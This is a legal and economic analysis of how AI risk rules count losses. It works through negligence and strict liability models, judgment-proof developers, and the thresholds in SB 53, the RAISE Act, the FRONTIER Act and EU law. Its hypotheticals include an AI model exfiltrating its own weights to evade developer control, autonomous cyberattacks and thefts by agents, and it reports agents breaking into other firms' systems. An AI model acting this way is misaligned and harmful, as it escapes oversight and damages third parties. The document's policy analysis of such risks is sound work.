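# Whose losses count in AI risk rules: the developer's own, other people's and the public's

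## Who can bear a loss, and why it matters to a developer

AI risk rules are the laws, court doctrines, contracts and company policies that push AI developers to take care. They include safety tests, which set conditions for building or releasing a model, and liability rules, which determine who pays after a model does damage. Frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, have the most at stake. Each law sets its own numerical cut-off for which firms belong to that group.

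An AI risk rule may count only the losses of the developer and its shareholders, or it may count harm to outsiders or losses that taxpayers cover. The choice matters because a company weighs the cost of a precaution only against the losses it would itself avoid. Economists call the losses it leaves out an externality, meaning a cost that one party's decision imposes on others and that the party does not pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this point to the chain of companies behind an AI product. The party that bears a loss is the one that invests in preventing it, so a rule that spares any party able to reduce the risk gives that party a reason to spend too little on doing so.

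### One outage, five bearers

Suppose a frontier developer sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to a large hosting company. The company hosts websites, payment systems and medical records for thousands of other organisations. While trying to clear a minor fault, the agent sends a bad configuration to every data centre at once. Everything the company hosts goes offline for a day and a half.

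Something similar happened in November 2026, though no AI was at fault. The service behind Microsoft Outlook began refusing connections on 12 November, and Microsoft needed roughly 36 hours to restore it everywhere, according to Bracewell's *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026), a law firm's guide for insurance policyholders. Microsoft blamed a software defect that had run harmlessly since July, a surge of traffic, and the loss of nearly 14 percent of one gateway's capacity.

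In the imagined outage, the developer and its owners lose first. The developer pays for repairs, refunds fees for work the agent never did, and loses some buyers. These are firm-borne losses, which a company has reason to care about even if no law requires it to.

The hosting company is a customer. It loses fees and owes its own clients compensation, but it can negotiate the price in its contract with the developer, a protection that people further removed from the developer do not have. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives an example of how strong this protection can be. A product costs 10 to make and, without safety features, causes its buyer 9 in expected losses, so an informed buyer treats its real price as 19. A rival spends 2 on safety, which cuts the buyer's expected loss to 3 and the real price to 15. The careless firm loses its market without any court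 being involved. This assumes that buyers know the risk of each firm's product. Shavell thinks commercial buyers often do, because they buy repeatedly and in quantity, but that ordinary consumers often do not. Even a big hosting company might not be able to judge the failure rate of a new agent.

When the law makes a provider liable for a customer's loss, the provider can also pass that loss back by raising its price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells an AI model to downstream firms and charges by the token, the unit of text in which AI companies bill. In the model, making the provider liable for accidents at those firms raises the fee but leaves safety investment and everyone's profits unchanged. A developer that has to pay for accidents therefore won't necessarily take more care. But this result applies to a loss shifted between two parties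 to a contract, with a fee that is free to adjust. A stranger pays no fee, so the provider can't use it to pass the stranger's loss back to them.

The third group is strangers who bought nothing from the developer, such as a shop that cannot take cards, a haulier whose trucks wait outside a closed port, or a hospital that has to postpone an operation. They had no chance to demand a safer agent or a discount for a risky one. Unless the law gives them a claim, these third-party losses never appear in the developer's accounts.

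When an insurer compensates the shop, it takes over the shop's loss, so a tally of the damage must count that loss only once. The insurer may then sue the developer to recover the money, a right called subrogation. It is hard to predict how much of the loss from an outage insurers will cover. For the Microsoft failure, Recamara (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*, reported that this would depend on policy wording and on waiting periods, the hours of disruption that must pass before cover begins. Bracewell explains that the wording leaves so much room for interpretation because insurers designed cyber policies around hackers, property policies around fire and wind, and liability policies around injury to someone else. A software failure at a supplier fits none of them well. The policyholder bears any loss the policy does not cover.

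Finally, public funds can bear a loss. In the imagined outage, emergency dispatchers fall back on radio, public hospitals pay overtime, and a government may decide that it cannot let the hosting company fail. *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage* (Sellers, 2026) lists sheriff's offices, courts and state agencies among the organisations that lost email in November. Such bodies are customers under their contracts, but taxpayers fund them, so the public can bear a loss that is formally a customer's.

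### Losses and transfers

Some of what the five groups lose is not a loss to society. Suppose the developer's shares fall by $10 billion the morning after the outage. Part of the fall reflects real costs that investors expect the company to pay, such as repairs and damages, which a careful tally already includes. Another part reflects customers moving to a competitor, whose shares rise, so wealth shifts from one company's investors to the other's. Adding the fall in the share price to the damage would therefore count some harm twice and count some transfers as losses.

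Damages are also transfers, so when the developer compensates the shopkeeper, the day of trade is still lost. Shavell leaves the distribution of gains and losses out of his social total because, he argues, taxes and benefits can correct it, though he concedes that a government might not use them that way. In his model, damages matter because a company that expects to pay them behaves differently beforehand.

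The developer itself has no reason to draw this distinction, because losing $10 billion of business to a rival hurts its shareholders as much as losing $10 billion of equipment in a fire. Left alone, a company will therefore work harder to prevent incidents that drive customers away, even harmless ones, than incidents that ruin other people without hurting its sales.

### Trigger, standard of care, compensable loss

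A rule can count a loss at three points, and a loss that counts at one of them may drop out at the next.

The earliest point is the trigger, the size and kind of harm that activates a safety duty or a government power. A statute might require a safety plan from any developer whose model could kill people or destroy property above a certain value. The outage destroyed no property, so if it also killed nobody, billions in lost trade would not trigger that statute.

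The standard of care is the level of precaution a person or company must take to avoid being found careless. American judges often apply the Hand rule, under which a company must take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which harms the court counts, and whether it includes the company's own. Compensable loss is loss for which a court will order payment. A court might find the developer careless and still award nothing to a shop that lost only sales.

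How much each of these matters depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it fell short of the standard of care. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as the exception for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Product liability falls between the two. Courts made it strict in the mid-twentieth century so that injured buyers would not have to prove fault, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a gradual return towards negligence for design and warning defects, where the injured person must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate.

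Negligence also requires a court to establish more than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a judge has to establish that the company caused the harm and how large the harm was. Under negligence, the judge must also determine what precautions the company took and which ones it should have taken. Determining what it should have done requires knowing how much each precaution costs and how far it lowers the risk, which is hard for a new kind of software.

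### What the developer buys

The basic model needs only a few symbols. Let x be what a company spends on precaution, and let p(x) be the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The company chooses x to make

x + p(x) × (the losses it will itself pay)

as small as possible. Society would like it to minimise

x + p(x) × (all losses).

The two expressions differ only in the brackets, which show whose losses count. If H stands for all losses, society's best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of expected harm, or 1 + p′(x)H = 0. This level does not minimize accidents, because a further precaution can cost more than the harm it prevents. In Shavell's textbook table, one precaution is worth buying because it costs 3 and lowers expected harm from 15 to 10. The next also costs 3 but lowers expected harm only from 10 to 8, so it is not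 worth buying.

In an invented example, the outage costs the developer $0.5 billion in repairs and refunds, third parties $20 billion, and public funds $4.5 billion, for a total of $25 billion. The example assumes that these are real losses, excluding transfers, and that the developer has borne the customer's share through refunds. Insurers are not listed separately because they only cover losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

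The developer can take two precautions. Measure A costs $50 million and cuts the chance of the outage from 2 percent to 1 percent. It might be a test environment where the agent tries each change before touching live machines. Measure B costs another $110 million and cuts the chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The table gives the developer's expected cost, which is its spending on precautions plus the probability-weighted losses it counts.

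| Losses the developer counts | No measure | A only | A and B | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own ($0.5B) | $10M | $55M | $162.5M | Neither |
| Its own and third parties' ($20.5B) | $410M | $255M | $262.5M | A |
| All losses ($25B) | $500M | $300M | $285M | Both |

A developer that counts only its own losses sensibly declines measure A, which costs $50 million and saves it $5 million. If it also counts third-party losses, A is clearly worth buying, but measure B is not, because it costs $110 million and saves $102.5 million. Adding the public's losses raises the saving from B to $125 million, which makes B worth buying too.

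A developer that bears 2 percent of the total loss will pay only for precautions that prevent at least $50 of expected harm per dollar spent. Measure A prevents $5 per dollar, so the developer will reject it even though it is an excellent bargain for society. If the developer also bears third parties' losses, its share rises to 82 percent and the threshold drops to about $1.22. A easily clears that threshold, but B, at about $1.14, just misses it. Leaving out losses to the public purse therefore doesn't affect decisions about cheap, effective precautions, but it can rule out expensive ones with a modest return, and a good deal of serious safety work may be like that.

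If a developer is rich enough to pay, strict liability makes it count whatever losses the courts will compensate, which reproduces the rows of the table. Under negligence, suppose a court counts all $25 billion of losses when it sets the standard of care, and so requires both measures, but orders payment only for the $20 billion that third parties lost. A developer that buys both measures is not negligent and expects to spend $162.5 million, while one that stops at A is negligent and expects to spend $255 million. The developer therefore buys B too, although no court will make it reimburse the taxpayer.

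*Tort Damages* (Arlen 1998), a survey of the economic literature, explains why. Under negligence, a company's expected liability jumps from nothing to the full award when its care falls below the standard, so an award well short of full compensation can still induce it to meet the standard. In the example, any award above $10.75 billion would be enough, which is less than half of what outsiders lose. If a legislature can fix only the award or the standard of care, it may do better to count a public loss in the standard.

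Negligence, though, can let a company do too much of a risky activity. A developer that has bought every precaution the court requires pays nothing for the outages that still happen. If the court requires only A, the developer's expected cost is $55 million while society's is $300 million, so the developer would sell a product worth a total of $100 million to those who benefit from it, at a large net loss to society. Under strict liability, a developer that had to pay for all losses, and could, would keep the product off the market. Courts could in principle ask whether the company should have released the product at all, but Shavell observes that they never find firms liable for producing too much, and that judging this would require a court to act like a central planner.

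### When the money runs out

So far the developer could pay any damages a court ordered. Suppose instead that it can pay at most $4 billion in damages before going bankrupt, while an outage causes $24.5 billion in losses to others, all compensable. The developer also loses half a billion dollars of its own, so the outage now costs it at most $4.5 billion.

Under strict liability, the developer doesn't buy measure A, even though it would prevent $250 million of expected harm. The developer's expected cost is $90 million without A (2 percent of $4.5 billion) and $95 million with it ($50 million for the measure plus 1 percent of $4.5 billion). Under a negligence rule that requires A, going without it still has an expected cost of $90 million, because a careless developer could lose everything it has. But the expected cost with A falls to $55 million ($50 million for the measure plus 1 percent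 of the developer's own $500 million loss), so the developer buys it.

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it might owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Shavell (1986) gave the standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like a liability of $30,000. A utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, because it has only the $100 million to lose. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

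His main result compares the two liability rules as a company's assets grow. Under strict liability, a company with very few assets takes no care, and care rises gradually with wealth. Under negligence, a poor company behaves the same way, because it prefers to be careless and risk the little it has. But at some level of assets, still smaller than the harm the company could do, its care jumps straight to the efficient amount. A smaller potential loss is enough to motivate care under negligence because taking the precaution removes the payout altogether, while under strict liability it only makes a payout less likely.

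In the example, the developer buys A under strict liability only if it can pay more than $4.5 billion. Under a negligence rule that requires A, being able to pay $2.25 billion is enough. A developer that can pay an amount between those figures therefore buys A only under the negligence rule. Below $2.25 billion, it doesn't buy A under either rule, as the third row shows.

| Rule, and the most the developer can pay in damages | No measure | A only | A and B | What it buys |
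|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $4B | $90M | $95M | $182.5M | Neither |
| Negligence demanding A, $4B | $90M | $55M | $162.5M | A |
| Negligence demanding A, $2B | $50M | $55M | $162.5M | Neither |
| Negligence demanding A and B, $4B | $90M | $95M | $162.5M | Neither |

The last row shows that a rule that counts every loss doesn't always produce the most safety. If a court includes the public loss in the standard of care, the developer must buy both measures to meet it, which is the best result for society. But a developer with $4 billion finds that standard too expensive to meet, and buying A alone would still leave it negligent, so it buys nothing. It would buy more safety under a standard that ignored the public loss.

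The advantage of negligence can disappear when a developer has few assets, and also when a court misjudges what care was due. Suppose the court wrongly excuses a developer that skipped A three times in ten, and wrongly condemns one that bought A just as often. With $4 billion at stake, skipping A then costs an expected $66 million and buying it costs $67 million, so negligence loses its advantage because skipping A is cheaper.

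Shavell argues that such errors usually make companies overspend on care, because a wrongful finding of negligence costs more than a little extra precaution. In one of his examples, a company facing a court that errs by one level of care a third of the time chooses high care where moderate care would be best. This reasoning applies only to companies with a great deal to lose. A developer able to pay all $24.5 billion would still buy A despite the court's errors, because its costs would be $128.5 million with A and $353 million without it. The same uncertainty makes a company with few assets careless. Shavell expects courts to have particular trouble judging care at firms that use new technology. He also notes that a company that researches a possible safety improvement can, perversely, create evidence that it could have made the improvement.

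Requiring proof of causation can have the same effect. Measure A halves the risk, so half of the outages at a developer that skips it would have happened even with A in place. If the court can tell which ones, and awards damages only for the outages A would have prevented, the expected cost of skipping A falls from $90 million to $50 million, and the developer skips it. Arlen reports the qualification, from work by Grady and Kahan in the 1980s, that the sudden jump in liability can disappear once a careless company pays only for the accidents its carelessness caused.

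Other economists dispute the ranking of the two rules. Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort that uses no money. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that when care does cost money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* concludes that society may do better, worse or equally well under negligence, depending on what precaution costs and how it works. Money matters partly because victims can't collect what a company has already spent on safety, which makes precaution slightly cheaper for a company facing bankruptcy. In the example, paying for A out of the $4 billion lowers its cost under strict liability only from $95 million to $94.5 million, still more than the $90 million cost of doing nothing. The effect could change the decision for a start-up whose safety budget is a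 large share of its wealth.

Whether the largest AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that they could pay for many kinds of claim, but that one major incident could overwhelm a developer's reserves. It cites insurers specialising in AI, who put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell cover, so they may have an interest in high estimates.

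Trout (2025), who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, lists a related distortion in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* called "charity hazard", in which a company takes less care because it expects a government to rescue it. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Suppose the developer in the example expects public money to cover all damages above $1 billion. Skipping A then costs it $30 million, which is less than the $50 million it would spend on A, so it has no financial reason to adopt A even under a negligence rule that works perfectly.

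Doubling damages, the textbook remedy when victims can trace only half of all accidents to their cause, has no effect on a company that cannot pay the original sum. Shavell examined the alternatives in 1986 and found a flaw in each. Compulsory insurance produces efficient care if insurers can observe what a company does and price its coverage accordingly. If they cannot, the fully insured company in his model takes no care, which is worse than leaving it uninsured with its few assets at risk. A minimum asset requirement keeps out companies that could easily have paid for the harm they were likely to cause, though not for the worst they might cause. Extending liability to a parent company helps where the parent has money and control. The threat of prison may deter people whom the threat of bankruptcy does not, but at considerable cost to the state.

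Direct safety regulation works even when a company has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, because the company must take the required steps before it may operate. It does not stop companies from releasing too much, because those that follow every requirement still do not pay for the harm that remains. The regulator also has to know which measures to require, and for a new model this is the same information the court had trouble finding.

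## California's billion-dollar test and the bills that copy it

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, but lets them choose the precautions. The law defines a catastrophe by a minimum number of casualties or a minimum dollar amount of damage, and developers can leave any other loss out of their plans. Most of the American bills that followed use nearly the same thresholds.

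### The definition

The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property" exceeds $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does something on a short list:

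- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", so software, data and money in a bank account can plausibly count alongside buildings. But under Section 22757.16, a loss in the value of equity, meaning shares and other ownership stakes, does not count as damage to or loss of property.

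The definition covers harm that has not happened yet, so a developer's duties begin before anyone is hurt. It sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A developer might therefore have to plan for a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing other people $2 billion in losses, which is an expected loss of $2 million, but not for a near-certain loss of $900 million.

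SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All such developers must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must write the catastrophe plan (the law calls it a frontier AI framework), and only they face penalties. A hospital's losses therefore belong in a plan if the dangerous model comes from a company above that threshold, but not if it comes from a smaller one. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's floor debate, reproduces a letter in which three business associations objected to this distinction. The associations cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small firms can build powerful models.

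### A late amendment

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. One earlier version set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The equity clause came later, apparently with the amendments of 5 September, 24 days before Newsom signed the bill.

The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the clause among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause harm. Elsewhere the analysis describes the clause as something that "clarifies" the bill. The floor analysis lists the clause without giving a reason. In the extracts it prints from their letter, the business groups complain about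 penalties, trade secrets and whistleblowing, but not about share prices.

The clause could be an exemption or a clarification, and the difference could matter in court. If a fall in share value would otherwise have counted as lost property, the legislature removed one kind of purely financial loss and presumably left the others in. If it would never have counted, "property" may have a narrower meaning than it appears to. The committee's analysis adds to the doubt because it describes the threshold at one point as damage to "rights in money or property", wording that seems to come from an earlier draft and is not in the enacted definition. A developer's lawyer could argue that the legislature dropped "rights in money" to exclude lost income. The state could reply that the act covers intangible property and requires courts to construe it liberally.

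### Five events

Where these words leave room for argument, the answers that follow are interpretation and not settled law.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for training AI models, lost almost $600 billion of market value, about 17 percent. DeepSeek had released a capable model that it claimed to have trained cheaply, and investors feared weaker demand for Nvidia's chips. The timing suggests a possible link to the equity clause, but the floor analysis does not mention Nvidia.

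DeepSeek's release does not meet SB 53's test even without the equity clause, because the model had not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The law's list of incidents already excludes ordinary competition. The equity clause matters when an incident on the list also lowers share prices. If an autonomous cyberattack ruined $300 million of equipment at a company whose market value then fell by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count. Without the clause, someone could argue that the fall in market value put the attack over the billion-dollar threshold.

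That is mostly sensible, since adding a fall in share value to the damage would overstate the loss to society. But the clause covers everyone's shares, so it excludes losses to pension funds invested in the attacked company as well as losses to the developer's own investors. The clause excludes only falls in value, so if a model stole $1.2 billion worth of shares, the theft would still be a loss of property, whatever happened to the price.

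The theft of a developer's own model weights is harder to classify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. If hackers copy weights that cost $2 billion to produce, the theft does not meet the definition, because the model did none of the things the definition lists. But if the model copies its own weights to an outside server, it has evaded its developer's control, which is on the list. It then matters whether the developer's own loss counts towards the billion dollars.

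The definition refers to "property", not "property of another", so read literally it includes whatever the developer loses apart from equity. The act's whistleblower provisions support this reading. They protect employees who report a danger "to the public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk", and those words would add little if every catastrophic risk were already a danger to the public. But the act's findings repeatedly mention protecting the public, and a developer that still has its own copy of the weights has lost only exclusive use of them, which is hard to value. The literal reading seems stronger, though a court could reject it. Even if a court accepted it, this reading would do little for safety, because a company with $2 billion invested in a model already wants to guard that model. The main effect might be to let a developer fill part of its catastrophe plan with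 security measures it would have bought anyway.

The act also covers weights in its list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Unauthorized access to weights, or copying of them, counts only when it "results in death or bodily injury". If a criminal group steals a dangerous model, the developer has nothing to report under this heading until somebody is hurt. The whistleblower part of the act also counts incidents that result in damage to or loss of property, so the theft alone might qualify. This makes little practical difference, because the wider wording affects only which employees the act protects, namely those who handle the risk of such incidents. The act still protects them only for reporting a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency rules.

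An autonomous cyberattack that costs hospitals $1.2 billion is clearly a listed type of incident, but it may not meet the billion-dollar threshold for property damage. Suppose the hospitals lose $700 million in ruined devices, destroyed data and ransom payments, and another $500 million in cancelled operations and staff overtime. Lost income and extra wages are arguably not damage to property, and without them the total is only $700 million. The amount does not matter if more than 50 patients die or suffer serious injury because treatment came too late. If criminals direct the model throughout, the attack is not on the list, because the cyberattack clause requires an absence of meaningful human oversight and the weapons clause does not include cyber weapons.

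Suppose copies of one AI agent empty 110,000 bank accounts over six months, taking $10,000 from each. The victims lose $1.1 billion, but each theft looks like a separate incident, and the act does not define "incident". The state could argue that every theft followed from one faulty update that the developer released. The developer would point to the different victims, dates and copies of the agent. Distinguishing between one large incident and many small ones makes no sense as a precaution, because a safeguard that prevents $1.1 billion in small thefts is worth as much as one that prevents a single theft of that size. The best defence of the distinction is that police, banks and existing law already deal with small thefts. The expert group that Newsom convened before SB 53 advised legislators to concentrate on risks beyond those that society already knows from earlier technologies.

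A city might lose computers and vehicles in an attack and then spend heavily on ambulances, shelters and police overtime. The destroyed property would count towards the threshold, since the definition does not distinguish between public and private owners. The emergency spending probably would not, because the city paid for a service and lost no property in the ordinary sense. This gap is odd, since incident reports under SB 53 go to an emergency agency. If a disaster destroyed $800 million in property and led to $600 million in emergency costs, society would lose $1.4 billion, but probably only $800 million would count towards the $1 billion threshold.

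### The price of ignoring a plan

SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework describing how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The act does not set a standard of care. Only California's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Victims cannot recover damages under the act, but it does not change their rights under other laws.

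In the earlier outage example, measure A cost the developer $50 million. Suppose a developer promises a precaution at that price in its framework and then skips it. If the state treats the failure as one violation, the developer saves $50 million and pays $1 million, while a developer that never promised the precaution pays nothing. SB 53 counts other people's losses in determining which dangers belong in a plan, but those losses barely affect the penalty for neglecting it.

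Disclosure may do more than the penalty. Buyers, investors and courts can read the frameworks, and large developers violate the law if they make materially false statements about them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill on these grounds. In a letter that the California Legislature reproduces, the company argued that without such a law, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety programs to compete. It also acknowledged that the requirements would formalize what it and several rivals were already doing. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic, and might affect only companies that would otherwise have dropped the practice.

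### New York and Congress

Other legislatures have adopted California's numbers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the current American bills all set the threshold above 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that an earlier federal draft defines catastrophic risk in largely the same way as the two state laws.

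A bill before the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3261, repeats California's threshold almost word for word. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would use a similar threshold to limit developers' liability.

The most developed federal proposal is the US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which has sponsors from both parties. Anthropic began circulating a rival draft, the AEGIS Act, in the autumn of 2026. The draft is private, so its terms are known only from press reports, such as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and lawyers' summaries, such as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

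| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1B in property damage or loss | The same | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1B in damage |
| Lost share value | Excluded | Excluded | Not public |
| Theft of weights | Reportable if someone is hurt | Reportable in every case | Not public |
| Power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary may issue an order | Commerce may ask a federal judge |
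| Maximum penalty | $1M per violation | $1M per violation per day; $10M for defying an order to stop | Not public |

The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list of incidents, so a criminal gang's attack on hospitals could count if the model gave the gang help that was not publicly available. Developers would have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody was harmed.

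The daily penalty also affects whether a developer saves money by skipping a precaution. After 50 days, a company that skipped a promised $50 million precaution could owe more in penalties than it saved.

For the largest developers, the bill would also create something close to a standard of care. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

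The FRONTIER test differs from the Hand rule, which judges precautions one at a time. Suppose a model offers $2 billion in benefits and carries $500 million in expected catastrophic harm. It passes the FRONTIER test even if the developer refuses a $50 million precaution that would halve the harm, although the Hand rule would require that precaution. On the other hand, the verifier would have to consider whether the model is worth releasing at all. Shavell observed that courts never consider this question when they judge a company's care.

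The test also compares all of a model's benefits with only some of its harms, so it will approve too many models. The bill does not restrict which benefits count, so a verifier could arguably include the developer's own profits. Harms count only if they meet the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes equity losses, every incident below the threshold, and probably emergency costs and lost income. The Commerce Department could partly correct this imbalance, because the bill requires it to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks.

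Verifiers would face little liability for other people's losses. The bill makes a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier could lose its license, but a hospital group that lost $1.2 billion in equipment could not sue it, even for gross carelessness.

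The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, when a catastrophic risk is "imminent". A preliminary judgment would be enough for an order of up to 45 days. A full written finding would allow a 90-day order, which the Secretary could renew by making a new finding. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

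Under Anthropic's draft, according to CNA, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The list of causes is also shorter. It covers only dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls, so a model that helped someone make nerve gas would apparently not qualify.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic stopped access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. That experience gives the company an obvious interest in the draft's limits on government, such as the high threshold and the need for a judge's approval. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act,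 CNA reports.

Anthropic's draft may exclude lost share value. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the policy paper behind the draft, recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. If the drafters also copied California's definition of property, the draft would exclude lost share value.

Both federal texts would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the Act's sponsors, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as the targets. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws alone, which should include ordinary negligence law. Victims of a catastrophe could then still sue the developer under state law, while federal law would set the developer's reporting duties.

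It is far from certain that either text will pass. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and BillTrack50's *US HR9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. In November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an early draft and one of several competing proposals. Another comes from Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

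### Europe's test without a number

The European Union's AI Act sets no threshold of deaths or euros. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from a model's reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread widely through the chain of companies that use the model.

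The EU does use numerical thresholds to decide which models the rule covers. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Regulators can also designate other models, and the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that they may consider a model's reach, which the EU presumes to be large when at least 10,000 registered businesses use it.

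Under this definition, the attack on the hospitals would be a danger to public health, and nobody would have to separate lost income from ruined machines. The 110,000 small thefts would also fit more easily, because wide repetition helps make a risk systemic. The definition covers the dangers that lead to emergency spending, though it does not mention the spending itself. It is unclear whether a shock to a rival's share price would count. The definition mentions the market and has no equity exclusion, but its emphasis on health, safety and rights suggests that the legislators did not have competitors' losses in mind. The EU test also covers harms with no obvious monetary value, such as large-scale manipulation, which CSIS identifies as a difference from the American bills.

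This breadth makes the rule less predictable. Neither a developer nor a court reviewing the regulator's decision can calculate whether a risk to "society as a whole" is large enough to require action.

### How high the line should be

A high damage threshold is easiest to defend when the government can stop a company from using its own product. A mistaken order could cost the developer billions and deprive its customers of a useful tool, and an official applying a vague standard could punish a company for unrelated reasons. A high threshold also keeps safety staff focused on disasters so large that the developer couldn't pay the damages, which makes liability rules much less effective.

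The American thresholds are less exact than they look. Applying them requires estimating damage that has not happened, with no stated probability, and judging what counts as property and as a single incident. Under SB 53 the developer makes that estimate. It has an incentive to put the worst case below $1 billion, and the act excuses a mistaken statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. The three business associations wanted a "brightline threshold" for whistleblowing and complained that SB 53 lacked one despite its casualty and dollar figures.

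Critics also object that the threshold is too high. Baker Botts observed in November 2026 that none of the incidents the leading AI companies had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The year's incidents included AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" depends on the catastrophic threshold. The writer suspects the sponsors set the threshold as low as they thought they could, and is glad it exists at all.

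Much of this disagreement comes from using one number to decide both when a developer must file a report and when it must switch off a model. A false alarm is a small burden in the first case and an enormous one in the second, so the harm that triggers a report should be much smaller than the harm that triggers a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act partly achieves this by making a stolen model reportable before anyone is hurt. SB 53 also came closer to it before the September amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those in which harm had already occurred.

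## Developers' own tests: safety frameworks and the investor prospectus

The leading AI companies had published safety plans before California's SB 53 required large developers to write them. These plans, usually called safety frameworks, describe which model capabilities would lead the company to add safeguards or stop work. A company that sells shares to the public must also write a prospectus, which tells investors what could cost them money. Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, now does both for the same models. A model that could help a terrorist kill thousands of people matters under the safety framework whatever happens to the share price. The prospectus covers risks to investors even when nobody is in danger, such as customers finding a model disappointing.

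### How much harm, and to whom

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that makes existing routes to such harm easier, and during development for one that opens up new routes. Anthropic used almost the same figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a lower threshold in a draft of February 2025, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

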